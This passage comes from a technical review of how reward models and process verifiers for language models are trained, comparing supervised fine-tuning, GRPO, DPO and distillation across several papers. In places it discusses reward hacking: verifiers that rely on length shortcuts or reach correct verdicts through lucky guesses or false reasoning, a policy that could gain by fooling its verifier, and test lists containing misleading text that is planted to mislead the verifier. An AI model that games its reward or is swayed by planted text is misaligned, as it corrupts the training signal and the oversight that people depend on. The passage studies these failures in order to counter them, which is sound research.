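New outputs can also help without labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces MetaRM, a meta-learning method that trains the reward model on the old preference labels while preserving its ability to tell the current policy's outputs apart. Repeating this for each new policy gave consistent improvement over three to four rounds on dialogue and summarisation data.

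MetaRM addresses the case where a reward model gives every new output nearly the same score and so can't guide training. But spreading the scores out does not ensure that better outputs get higher scores. If the reward model prefers long answers and length is no longer a sign of quality, larger differences between its scores could make training favor long answers even more.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL, which combines labelled pairs from a source domain with unlabelled texts from a target domain. Part of the model, the critic, learns to distinguish the two domains from the model's internal representations of the texts. The rest of the model learns to make those representations indistinguishable, while a reward head learns from the source labels with the usual pairwise loss. The method rests on a bound:

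target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) · distance between the domains

K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training is meant to reduce both terms on the right.

The results depended on the kind of shift. The last column shows a reward model trained on target labels, which DIAL does without:

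| Shift | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to informal posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL matched target labels when only the language changed, but it closed only 14% of the gap on essays, where two simpler methods did slightly better. Wu and Choudhury did not test a policy that changes during training. That case could be harder because the new outputs may be better or worse overall than the old ones. If the model learns to represent both sets alike, it may no longer detect the difference in quality that it should reward.

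Another approach is to create harder training examples. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes PRISM, which adds hard negatives (wrong examples that are difficult to tell from right ones) without new human labels. PRISM trains the reward model to rank steps against each other and increases the difficulty during training. The paper argues that developers should judge a process reward model by its effect on the policy, which fits the earlier cases where static test scores did not predict training results.

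### How much retraining can fix

The methods differ most in the labels they need:

| Method | Labels on new outputs |
|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Preferences for 1,000 instructions per round in Wolf and colleagues' tests |
| PRIME | Automatic marks for 1,024 solutions per cycle |
| Off-policy correction | None |
| MetaRM and DIAL | None, but they need unlabelled new outputs |

PRIME gives the clearest evidence that the static dataset causes the problem, because updating EurusPRM with an ordinary supervised loss reversed its decline in accuracy. The labels for this take little effort to produce when a program can mark the answers. The evidence for preference data is less clear. Wolf and colleagues reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and most of Ackermann and colleagues' gain came from the penalty.

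More labels would not remove every mistake, because people disagree about preferences. Wang and colleagues cite average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data and found that, for about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average favoured the response the labeller had rejected. Reversing the labels of the pairs where the models favoured the rejected response most strongly made a new reward model more accurate on validation data. This error came from bad labels, and labelling new outputs in the same way would reproduce it.

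None of these experiments compares supervised retraining with reinforcement learning on the same new outputs. The reward models also give scores without written reasoning, so the results don't show whether a verifier that copies stored reasoning would adapt as well as EurusPRM did.

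## How is a verifier trained by reinforcement learning?

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reasons about each part of a solution before giving its verdict. The verifier is trained as a policy normally would be, with part of a stored solution as its prompt and the judgement as its response. The policy's solutions were collected and labelled beforehand, so only the judgements are generated during training. PRIME's reward model, by contrast, keeps receiving new policy outputs, but it learns from them by supervised training and writes no reasoning.

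The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the policy and the verifier started from the same model.

### Cutting solutions into chunks

A process verifier judges a solution step by step, so the solution must first be divided into steps. Many researchers split solutions at blank lines, but this can separate an equation from the sentence that announces it. Xiong and colleagues instead trained the policy to divide its own solutions into chunks, each with one purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation. They had Llama-3.1-70B divide some of the policy's correct solutions into chunks, kept the divided solutions whose text was otherwise unchanged, and fine-tuned the policy on them.

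The 7B policy then wrote an average of 6.8 chunks per solution, compared with 9.9 steps when solutions were split at blank lines. It still solved 73.3% of a set of 500 maths problems. Chunks helped more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. With the 1.5B model and one kind of label, they raised the ProcessBench score from 31.0 to 36.2 for the verifier trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 23.9 to 24.1 for the supervised one.

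### From completions to labels

The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers dropped the problems on which it always succeeded or always failed. This left 40,000 problems. From the end of each chunk, the policy then wrote 16 completions. Write Qᵢ for the share of completions after chunk i that reach the right answer. Xiong and colleagues compared three rules for labelling a chunk as correct:

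- Absolute: Qᵢ > 0
- Ratio: Qᵢ / Qᵢ₋₁ > γ
- Effective reward: Qᵢ + α · (Bᵢ − Bᵢ₋₁) > 0, where B = 1 − (1 − Q)⁴

B is the chance that at least one of four completions succeeds. For the 7B model, γ was 0.7 and α was 0.8. With these values, the rules give the following labels:

| Successes out of 16, before and after the chunk | Absolute | Ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
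| 8, then 4 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 8, then 2 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1, then 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The absolute rule accepts a chunk that greatly lowers the policy's chance of success, as long as one completion still succeeds. The other two rules account for the change in that chance. All three have the problem that a chunk's label depends on which policy writes the completions.

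Sixteen completions also give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50% both before and after a harmless chunk, sampling noise alone will make the ratio rule label the chunk as wrong about 17% of the time.

Labelling for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs. For the 1.5B model, it required 16 completions for each of nearly 3.5 million chunks, or about 55 million in total.

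### One GRPO step

The verifier's prompt contains the problem, the earlier chunks and the chunk to judge. The verifier writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. Each training step uses 1,024 chunks, and the verifier judges each one four times.

Suppose the four judgements of one chunk receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75, and the standard deviation is √((3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4), or 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58. Every token in a judgement gets that judgement's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update. If only one of the four judgements had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and each of the others would have received −0.58.

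If all four verdicts are the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The chunk then gives no gradient, even if all four verdicts are wrong. A verifier that gives the right verdict with probability p will give four identical verdicts with probability

p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

This is 12.5% when p is 0.5, 66% when p is 0.9 and 96% when p is 0.99. It is also 96% when p is 0.01, so the verifier rarely learns from a chunk that it confidently misjudges.

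### Loss of entropy and unbalanced labels

Entropy measures how varied a model's sampled text is. In Xiong and colleagues' first runs, the verifier's entropy fell quickly, especially for the 7B model. The verifier began to give the same verdict all four times it judged a chunk, and its performance stopped improving after about 200 steps.

Their remedy was to relax a limit on the size of each update. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the verifier sampled the judgement, and let A be the advantage. The token contributes

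min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − 0.2, 1 + 0.28) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. When A is positive, raising ρ above the upper limit brings no further benefit. Implementations often use 0.2 on both sides. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper value to 0.28, a change known as "clip higher".

A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2% before the limit applies. The change makes no difference to a token that already has a probability of 90%, because that probability cannot grow by even 20%. The looser limit therefore helps unlikely tokens, including those that lead to a less common verdict. In the run that Xiong and colleagues plotted, entropy and training reward both stayed higher.

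The labels caused another problem because more chunks were labelled correct than wrong. For the 1.5B model, the share labelled correct was 70.2% under the absolute rule and 56.5% under the ratio rule. Suppose a verifier cannot yet tell good chunks from bad ones and answers "Positive" with probability q. Under the ratio rule, its average reward is

0.565 · q + 0.435 · (1 − q) = 0.435 + 0.13 · q

The verifier can raise this reward just by answering "Positive" more often. As q approaches 1, the four verdicts nearly always agree and the gradient disappears. With equal numbers of both labels, the average reward is 0.5 for any q, so the verifier can get a higher reward only by telling the chunks apart. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded chunks from the larger class until the classes were equal in size.

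Without this balancing, the 7B verifier became too lenient. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 72.8% on correct solutions but fell from 58.9% to 35.8% on flawed ones. The overall score fell by 12.6 points under the ratio rule, 12.5 with effective-reward labels and 13.8 with absolute labels.

### What the ablation separates

Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the ProcessBench scores of verifiers trained on ratio labels:

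| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without reasoning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with reasoning | 23.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, without reasoning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, without balancing | – | 47.9 |

For the 1.5B model, nearly all of the gain came with reinforcement learning, which added 10.2 points without written reasoning and 13.1 with it. Written reasoning made little difference: it lowered the score by 1.0 point with supervised training and raised it by 1.9 with reinforcement learning.

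At 7B, reasoning mattered far more. Reinforcement learning without reasoning scored 12.2 points above the supervised baseline, and adding reasoning raised the score another 12.6. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model has more reasoning ability for the verifier to use. But the table has no score for rejection-sampling fine-tuning at 7B, so it doesn't show whether supervised training could have used that ability too.

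The 12.2-point gain is also not clearly due to reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues describe balancing as a step in their reinforcement-learning method. The supervised baseline was trained on whole solutions, with a label after every chunk, and is lenient in the same way as the unbalanced verifier. On the easiest part of ProcessBench, it judged 78.5% of correct solutions correctly but only 37.5% of flawed ones. Since balancing added 12.6 points to the full method's score, a balanced supervised baseline might have reduced the difference. The appendix also lists this baseline's score as 38.7 instead of 35.7, which would reduce the gain to 9.2 points.

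The low ProcessBench score is better evidence against rejection-sampling fine-tuning than the training loss, which Xiong and colleagues also cite. The loss levelled off quickly, which they take to mean that offline training cannot capture the complexity of the task. But the loss counts every token of the judgement, and only a few of those tokens give the verdict. If the model wrote the training judgements itself, it already assigned high probability to most of their tokens, so the loss may have levelled off because it had little room to fall.

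Supervised verifiers can score higher still. *GPRM* (2026) reports 72.3 on ProcessBench for a 4-billion-parameter verifier labelled "SFT", compared with 61.9 for the 7B *STEPWISER* verifier's best single-judgement score. The GPRM verifier's base model and training data may account for much of the difference, so this doesn't show that supervised training is better. In the same table, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 61.2 and o1-mini 87.9 as judges.

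The 7B verifier scored 61.9 with effective-reward labels and 53.8 with absolute labels, so the choice of label changed its score by up to 8.1 points. The choice hardly mattered for the 1.5B verifier, whose scores ranged from 34.8 to 36.2. The verifier from *RL Tango*, whose reward depends only on its verdict about the final answer, scored 43.9. Xiong and colleagues conclude from this that a verifier learns more from step labels than from outcome labels, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

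Letting the 7B verifier judge each chunk eight times and taking the majority verdict added between 1.3 and 2.2 points.

### Using the verifier to find better solutions

Xiong and colleagues also used the verifier to guide the policy. The policy writes one chunk, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the policy deletes the chunk and tries again from the same point, up to five times. These are average accuracies on two sets of maths problems, with ratio labels:

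| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 31.2% | 57.4% |
| With supervised verifier | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| With *STEPWISER* verifier | 36.9% | 63.3% |

The *STEPWISER* verifier helped most, but it beat the supervised one by only about 2 points, compared with nearly 25 on ProcessBench for the 7B model. A large gain in finding errors may therefore bring a modest gain in solving problems.

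The *STEPWISER* verifier also rejected more text. At 1.5B, the policy discarded 885 tokens per solution on average on one of the two sets, compared with 476 with the supervised verifier. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as better error detection. But some of the benefit could come from strictness, since the strictest of the three supervised verifiers at this size also gave the best accuracy. Matching the verifiers' rejection rates would show how much of the benefit came from better error detection.

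In another test, the verifier chose training data for the policy. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem. Among those with the right answer, the verifier selected the best by averaging its scores for each solution's chunks. Fine-tuning the 7B policy on these solutions raised its accuracy from 60.1% to as much as 63.0%, compared with 61.9% using the best supervised verifier and 60.9% using the final answer alone to select solutions.

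In both tests, the verifier judged chunks from the policy whose solutions it had trained on, or from that policy's starting model. The results therefore give little evidence of how it would judge chunks from a policy that had changed a lot.

### The same method for preferences

The method also works when the label is a preference between two responses. The verifier reads both, writes its reasoning and picks one. GRPO rewards it for picking the preferred response.

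Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the JudgeLM training set, which has 100,000 examples with GPT-4's scores for each pair of responses. They then tested on held-out JudgeLM pairs and on PandaLM, a separate set of 1,000 pairs with human labels. The table shows agreement with the labels, in per cent:

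| Model and training | JudgeLM | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| 3B, supervised | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| 7B, before training | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| 7B, supervised | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 78.3 |

On held-out JudgeLM pairs, which resemble the training data, reinforcement learning beat supervised training by only 0.1 and 1.7 points. On PandaLM, it led by 7.1 and 4.7 points. This pattern is consistent with supervised training limiting generalisation, and a developer who tested only on the JudgeLM pairs would have missed most of the advantage. However, GRPO also trained the models to write out reasoning before their scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of reasoning.

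Part of the gain depended on a detailed reward. A judgement earned 2 points for putting the responses in the right order and lost 1.5 for the wrong order. It also earned up to 1 point for scores close to GPT-4's, 0.2 for a large enough gap between the two scores, and 1 for the right format. If GPT-4 had given 8 and 5, a judgement of 7 and 5 would earn 2 + 0.6 + 1, or 3.6 points. A judgement of 5 and 7 would earn −1.5 + 1, or −0.5.

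When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed the rewards for closeness and for the gap, the 7B model's F1 score on PandaLM fell from 75.1 to 70.4. The supervised model scored 68.0, so rewarding little more than the right order kept only about a third of the advantage over supervised training. Rewarding longer reasoning also lowered the score, to 71.3.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also argue that supervised training helps less on subjects where more of the questions need reasoning. Their evidence is a trend line through five subject areas, which explains about half of the variation. Five subject areas are too few to establish the pattern.

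*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a verifier trained with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (GRPO). The researchers found that the model took shortcuts in some of the sampled judgements when it was given a hint while writing them, and they gave this as a reason for adding reinforcement learning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the 27-billion-parameter model with and without reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 84.5 to 86.0 on RewardBench and from 67.0 to 69.0 on RMB, both tests of preference judgements. These gains are much smaller than the 13.1-point difference between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *STEPWISER*, although the models, tasks and scores all differ.

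*RM-R1* trains a verifier first to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then with GRPO. The verifier receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Because GRPO rescales rewards, these values give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Chen, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability. Training on copied reasoning also accounted for the better performance of some of Liu, Yu and colleagues' frozen judges.

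### Right verdicts from wrong reasoning

All these verifiers earn most or all of their reward for the verdict, so training can reinforce lucky guesses, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. A judgement can also reach the right verdict through false statements. In one example from *STEPWISER*, Cindy's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, and the solution assumes, without any basis in the problem, that she has two of each. The next chunk of the solution states only that her English book weighs 3 pounds, which is true, and the verifier correctly answers "Positive". But its reasoning lists the two maths books and two science books among the facts given in the problem. In training, this judgement would have earned the full reward, and GRPO would have reinforced the false statement along with the rest of the judgement.

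Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often verifiers judging preferences reach the right verdict for flawed reasons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the verifiers' reasons with those people had written for the same pairs of responses. In many of the models they tested, 20% to 30% of the right verdicts came with flawed reasons, and the figure was 44% for a 7B version of *RM-R1*. But in maths problems, a right answer almost never came from invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers that a bad argument rarely reaches the right one.

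These figures may be somewhat too high, because a verifier can give a good reason that the human labeller did not mention. In a small check of 49 judgements, the closest version of the comparison agreed with human assessments of the reasons about 92% of the time.

Guessing alone could produce figures of this size. Suppose a verifier finds the real difference between the responses in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be correct on 70% of pairs, and 43% of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

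Reinforcement learning can still work when a verifier sometimes guesses at random, because guesses are wrong half the time and earn less reward on average than sound reasoning. They mostly add noise to the training signal. A shortcut that is usually right does more damage. If preferring the longer response gives the right verdict 80% of the time and careful checking gives it 75% of the time, rewarding correct verdicts favours the shortcut.

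A stricter condition for the reward makes guesses less likely to earn it. *J1* (2025) adds rewards for consistency, to keep the verifier from preferring a response because of its position. If a verifier must be right in both orders of the two responses to earn the reward, as in Singh and colleagues' test, random guesses succeed only a quarter of the time. The verifier can still rely on length, though, because the same response is longer in either order.

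Wang, Wang and colleagues reward the reasons as well:

reward = 0 for a wrong verdict

reward = 1 + λ · c for a right verdict

Here c is 1 if the verifier's main points match those in the human explanation closely enough, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted judgement gets a reward of −1. If the second of the four judgements in the worked step was right by luck, then with λ = 0.5 the rewards become 1.5, 1, 0 and 1.5, and the advantages are 0.82, 0, −1.63 and 0.82. The lucky guess has an advantage of 0, so GRPO no longer reinforces it. The extra term also gives a gradient when all four verdicts are right but only some of the reasons are.

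They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, once with this reward and once with a reward for the verdict alone. On held-out pairs, the models rewarded for their reasons did better from about step 70. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a related approach, supervising both the criteria a verifier writes and its judgement on each one.

Human explanations are expensive, so Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained a second reward model to predict the combined reward for data without them. This model faces the same distribution shift as any other verifier, because the judgements it scores change as the first verifier learns. They therefore kept training it, with a supervised loss, on new judgements of the pairs that do have human explanations. The results were comparable to those with human explanations for all the data.

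*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score a verifier without a second model. The verifier decides whether an image matches a written prompt. If it doesn't, the verifier must also draw a box around the error. The box's score is the area where it overlaps a labelled box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For example, two 10-by-10 boxes offset sideways by 2 units overlap in an area of 80 and cover 120, so the score is 0.67. A verifier that guesses "False" (no match) without finding the error will usually draw the box in the wrong place and score close to 0.

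Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared boxes with written explanations, which another language model checked. Accuracy on ViVerBench, a test of image verification, was nearly identical. One verifier scored 66.1% with boxes and 66.2% with explanations, and another scored 67.1% and 67.0%. But checking boxes takes about a thousandth of the time and involves no language model that the verifier's explanations could mislead.

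Zhang, Liu and colleagues also changed how the rewards combine. If the box reward is multiplied by the verdict reward, the verifier learns nothing about locating an error when its verdict is wrong. For a verifier that is 65% accurate, the signal-to-noise ratio of the box gradient is at most 65% of what it would be without the multiplication. They therefore copied every faulty image into a separate task that rewards only the box. This raised one verifier's accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% and the other's from 67.1% to 68.0%. Before reinforcement learning, the two had scored 65.0% and 65.4%.

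These gains are small, and none of the reported comparisons includes a verifier trained on the same images with a reward for the verdict alone, so it is unclear how much the boxes helped. Separating the tasks also weakens the protection against guessing. The box task contains only faulty images, so a verifier can learn to locate errors there and still earn the verdict reward by guessing on the main task.

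## Which part of the reinforcement-learning recipe improves generalisation?

*STEPWISER* and *JudgeLRM* both report better verifiers from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning with GRPO usually differs from supervised fine-tuning in four ways, any of which could explain the gain. The verifier writes out its reasoning, learns from wrong judgements as well as right ones, trains on newly generated judgements instead of stored ones, and has a different training objective.

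Xiong and colleagues' ablation separated reasoning from the other three, and reasoning helped their 7B verifier far more than their 1.5B one.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained code verifiers with and without these ingredients. Each verifier reads a programming problem and two to five programs, then has to pick the only one that passes every test. The researchers labelled the programs by running them. Random guessing would be right 32.1% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

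The training set has 50,000 lists of programs for 1,247 problems. Four open models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters wrote the programs, and all the programs in a list come from the same model. The wrong programs pass at most half of their tests, so they are fairly easy to reject. Four test sets use other problems:

- Held-out lists resemble the training lists.
- Lists from stronger policies contain programs by larger models from the same four families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters.
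- Near-correct lists contain wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of their tests.
- Adversarial lists contain misleading text, such as a claim that a wrong program is the competition's reference solution.

Every verifier in the main experiments trained on the same stored lists, so none had the advantage of newer policy outputs. Most started from versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned to write long reasoning. Each made 781 updates with 64 examples at a time. These are the average accuracies on the four test sets, in per cent:

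| Training | Judgements | Learns from | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Stored | Right ones | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO | Stored | Right and wrong | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| RAFT | Fresh | Right ones | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| GRPO | Fresh | Right and wrong | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

RAFT is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh judgements. The verifier judges each list several times, trains on up to five of the judgements with the right verdict, and then samples new ones. DPO instead trained on pairs of right and wrong judgements, sampled beforehand from the untrained models. The supervised verifiers learned to imitate the right judgements from the same collection.

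The four methods cover all four combinations of two choices: whether the verifier trains on stored or fresh judgements, and whether it learns from right judgements alone or from wrong ones too. The table therefore gives two estimates of the effect of each choice. At 14B, using fresh judgements adds 6.7 points when the verifier also learns from wrong judgements and 8.6 points when it does not. Learning from wrong judgements adds about twice as much, 13.3 points with fresh judgements and 15.3 points with stored ones.

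The difference between DPO and GRPO falls from 23.27 points at 1.5B to 9.17 at 7B and 6.65 at 14B. Dropping wrong judgements from GRPO lowers the score by a similar amount at every size (12.1, 12.3 and 13.3 points). At both 7B and 14B, DPO on stored judgements beats RAFT on fresh ones. Stored judgements can therefore train a good verifier, provided the training uses wrong judgements as well as correct ones.

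### The objective changes too

These comparisons do not isolate the training objective, because a verifier needs a different loss to learn from wrong judgements. If a verifier judges a hard list 16 times and is right only once, GRPO gives the right judgement an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one −0.26, leaving aside the penalty for bad formatting. If all 16 judgements of an easy list are right, every advantage is 0 and the verifier learns nothing from that list. RAFT gives every judgement it trains on the same weight. It trains on one judgement of the hard list and five of the easy one, so the list that the verifier has already mastered gets more weight.

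The cap of five is one way to limit this. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the 14B verifier on all the right judgements, its accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 67.2% with the cap. They attribute the drop to overfitting to easy lists. Another version of RAFT, with clipped updates, reached 60.4%. Leaving out wrong judgements could therefore lower accuracy at 14B by anywhere from 13 to 29 points, depending on how the method weights the right ones.

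A variant of GRPO that uses less compute samples judgements for 256 lists at once and makes four updates before sampling again. It averaged 39.0% at 1.5B, 55.5% at 7B and 75.3% at 14B. At the two larger sizes, it did little or no better than DPO. Training on slightly outdated judgements may explain why it did worse than ordinary GRPO, but so may its much tighter limit on each update and its different way of calculating updates.

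### Many small verifiers never reached a verdict

A judgement counts as wrong in the accuracy tests if it ends without a readable verdict. The 1.5B verifier trained with DPO often kept writing without stopping, and only 43% of its judgements contained a readable verdict. Dividing each verifier's accuracy by its share of readable verdicts shows how often those verdicts were right:

| Training | Readable, 1.5B | Right if readable, 1.5B | Readable, 7B | Right if readable, 7B | Readable, 14B | Right if readable, 14B |
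|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43% | 49% | 94% | 59% | 99% | 74% |
| RAFT | 73% | 44% | 85% | 62% | 97% | 69% |
| GRPO | 99% | 45% | 93% | 70% | 96% | 84% |

At 1.5B, the three methods give similar results when the verifier reaches a verdict. DPO's 49% does not show that it is the best method, because the readable judgements may come from easier lists. Most of GRPO's advantage at this size seems to come from training the verifier to finish its judgements, which the reward encourages by subtracting a point for bad formatting. GRPO also reduced the number of malformed judgements from Liu, Yu and colleagues' distilled judges.

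When only readable verdicts are counted, GRPO still leads DPO by about 10 points at both 7B and 14B, so the larger verifiers do differ in judgement. This casts some doubt on Venkatkrishna and colleagues' conclusion that fresh judgements matter less as verifiers grow.

GRPO also beat DPO on the second measure, which scores how well the verifiers ranked the programs in each list by comparing them in pairs. A perfect order scores 100, and an order that carries no information scores 0. GRPO's lead was 5.6 points at 1.5B, 12.4 at 7B and 10.5 at 14B. The 1.5B figure is unreliable because the measure discards unreadable verdicts, and so few of the DPO verifier's comparisons at that size were readable.

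### Longer reasoning helps large verifiers most

To test whether long reasoning helps, the researchers also used GRPO to train ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models, which still explain their answers but more briefly. With both kinds of model limited to 4,096 tokens, the verifiers that started from reasoning models scored 2.4 points higher at 1.5B, 1.3 at 7B and 8.4 at 14B. Raising the reasoning models' limit to 16,384 tokens during training, as in the GRPO results above, added another 6.6, 13.7 and 17.9 points.

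Long reasoning therefore improves results by up to 26 points at 14B, more than training on fresh judgements or on wrong ones does. Some of the gain from long reasoning may come from the starting models, because the reasoning models had already been trained on text written by a stronger model.

### Which ingredients help on unfamiliar programs?

An ingredient that adds the same number of points to every test makes a verifier better without making it generalise better. The table shows how many points each ingredient adds to the 14B verifier on each test set:

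| Ingredient added | Held-out | Stronger policies | Near-correct | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgements (DPO to GRPO) | 5.5 | 9.3 | −0.7 | 12.6 |
| Wrong judgements (RAFT to GRPO) | 12.5 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| Long reasoning (chat model to reasoning model) | 24.6 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 29.4 |

All three ingredients help more with stronger policies and adversarial text than with familiar lists. At 7B, however, fresh judgements add between 11 and 12 points on each of these three tests, so their extra benefit on unfamiliar programs appears only at 14B.

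On near-correct programs, by contrast, fresh judgements add 1.9 points at 7B and nothing at 14B, and only long reasoning makes a large difference. Unfinished judgements also complicate this result. On near-correct lists, only 90% of the 14B GRPO verifier's judgements had a readable verdict, compared with 99% for DPO. Among readable verdicts, GRPO was right 74% of the time and DPO 68%. Fresh judgements may have made the verifier more accurate when it finished, but less likely to finish.

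The GRPO verifiers lost an average of 5.2 points between familiar lists and stronger policies, across all sizes and reasoning lengths, which is within the range Singh and colleagues measured for old verifiers. Supervised fine-tuning did not make the loss unusually large. The supervised 14B verifier lost 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 for GRPO, 8.2 for DPO and 9.5 for RAFT. At 7B, the supervised verifier lost the least. Its main weakness was low accuracy on every test, including familiar lists.

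Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether more varied data would help by training 1.5B verifiers on a mixture that included stronger policies, near-correct programs and adversarial text. For DPO, RAFT and the cheaper form of GRPO, accuracy on the three unfamiliar tests changed by no more than 1.1 points. The small verifiers may have been too weak to benefit, since many of their scores were close to chance. The experiment didn't include larger verifiers, so it is weak evidence about how much newer policy outputs would help them.

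The ranking of the ingredients may depend on the model family. With Olmo3-7B, RAFT did slightly better than DPO, whereas DPO did better with Qwen. GRPO beat RAFT by only 5.4 points with Olmo3-7B, compared with 12.3 for the 7B Qwen verifier. The researchers trained each verifier with one random seed, so small differences could also be due to chance.

The differences shrink when the verifiers choose the best of 16 programs written by a 7B coding model for new competition problems. A random choice solves 15.6% of the problems and a perfect choice solves 26.2%. The 14B GRPO verifier reached 24.8%, DPO 23.8% and RAFT 23.3%, while the verifier with shorter reasoning reached only 18.6%. Each result is uncertain by about 2.5 points, so this test does not clearly show that GRPO is better than DPO.

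The researchers estimate that training the 14B verifier also cost about a fifth as much with DPO as with GRPO. Each update cost $7.09 with DPO, including the cost of making the stored judgements, and $36.99 with GRPO, or about $5,500 and $28,900 over 781 updates. The 14B verifier trained with DPO also cost less to train than the 7B verifier trained with GRPO and scored 8.8 points higher, although a larger verifier costs more to run.

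### Fresh judgements with a teacher

GRPO trains the verifier on fresh judgements but rewards only the verdict. A teacher model can instead guide the verifier's choice of words throughout the judgement. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the verifier itself as the teacher. A model often misses an error in a plausible solution but can find it when given a correct solution for comparison.

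Their method works as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution to a training problem.
2. The verifier judges it without seeing a reference solution.
3. A copy of the same model, which does see a reference solution, acts as the teacher.
4. Training brings the verifier's probabilities for its judgement closer to the teacher's.

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model can train the verifier to recover from its own mistakes, much as the expert does in DAgger. The teacher also provides a training signal when every sampled verdict is wrong, a case where GRPO provides none.

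Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifiers in a loop. The policy wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the policy revised it if it was rejected, for up to 20 rounds. The test problems were maths questions that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, and half of them were questions it had failed in all 32 attempts.

The policy reached 27.4% accuracy on the easier half with the new verifier, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one, and its accuracy on the harder half roughly doubled to 5.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's judgements did not help, and reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict helped only slightly.

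The supervised verifier and the new one learned from the same kind of teacher, so the teacher's access to a reference solution alone cannot explain why only the new one succeeded. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that the supervised verifier made errors when it had to continue from its own text. This is the imitation-learning problem that Ross and colleagues analysed.

However, the experiment does not show whether fresh judgements are enough without a reward. The new verifier's loss has two parts:

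loss = distillation loss + λ · verdict loss

The verdict loss is reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict, and λ sets its weight. The main comparison includes the verdict reward alone and both losses together, but not distillation alone. It shows that adding a teacher to training that already uses fresh judgements and a verdict reward helps a great deal on this task.

The task also puts the verdict reward at a disadvantage, because the policy needs useful explanations as well as correct verdicts, and rewarding verdicts does not directly train a verifier to write better explanations. To measure how much explanations help, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one. On the easier half of the problems, explanations from an untrained verifier then raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and explanations from the new verifier added another 3.2.

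A later experiment kept the new verifier frozen and trained the policy to use its explanations. An answer key supplied the policy's reward, so the policy could not gain by fooling the verifier. On the harder problems, the accuracy of the policy's first attempts, made before it received any feedback, rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. A frozen verifier can therefore help a changing policy if its judgements serve as advice instead of as the reward.

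### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

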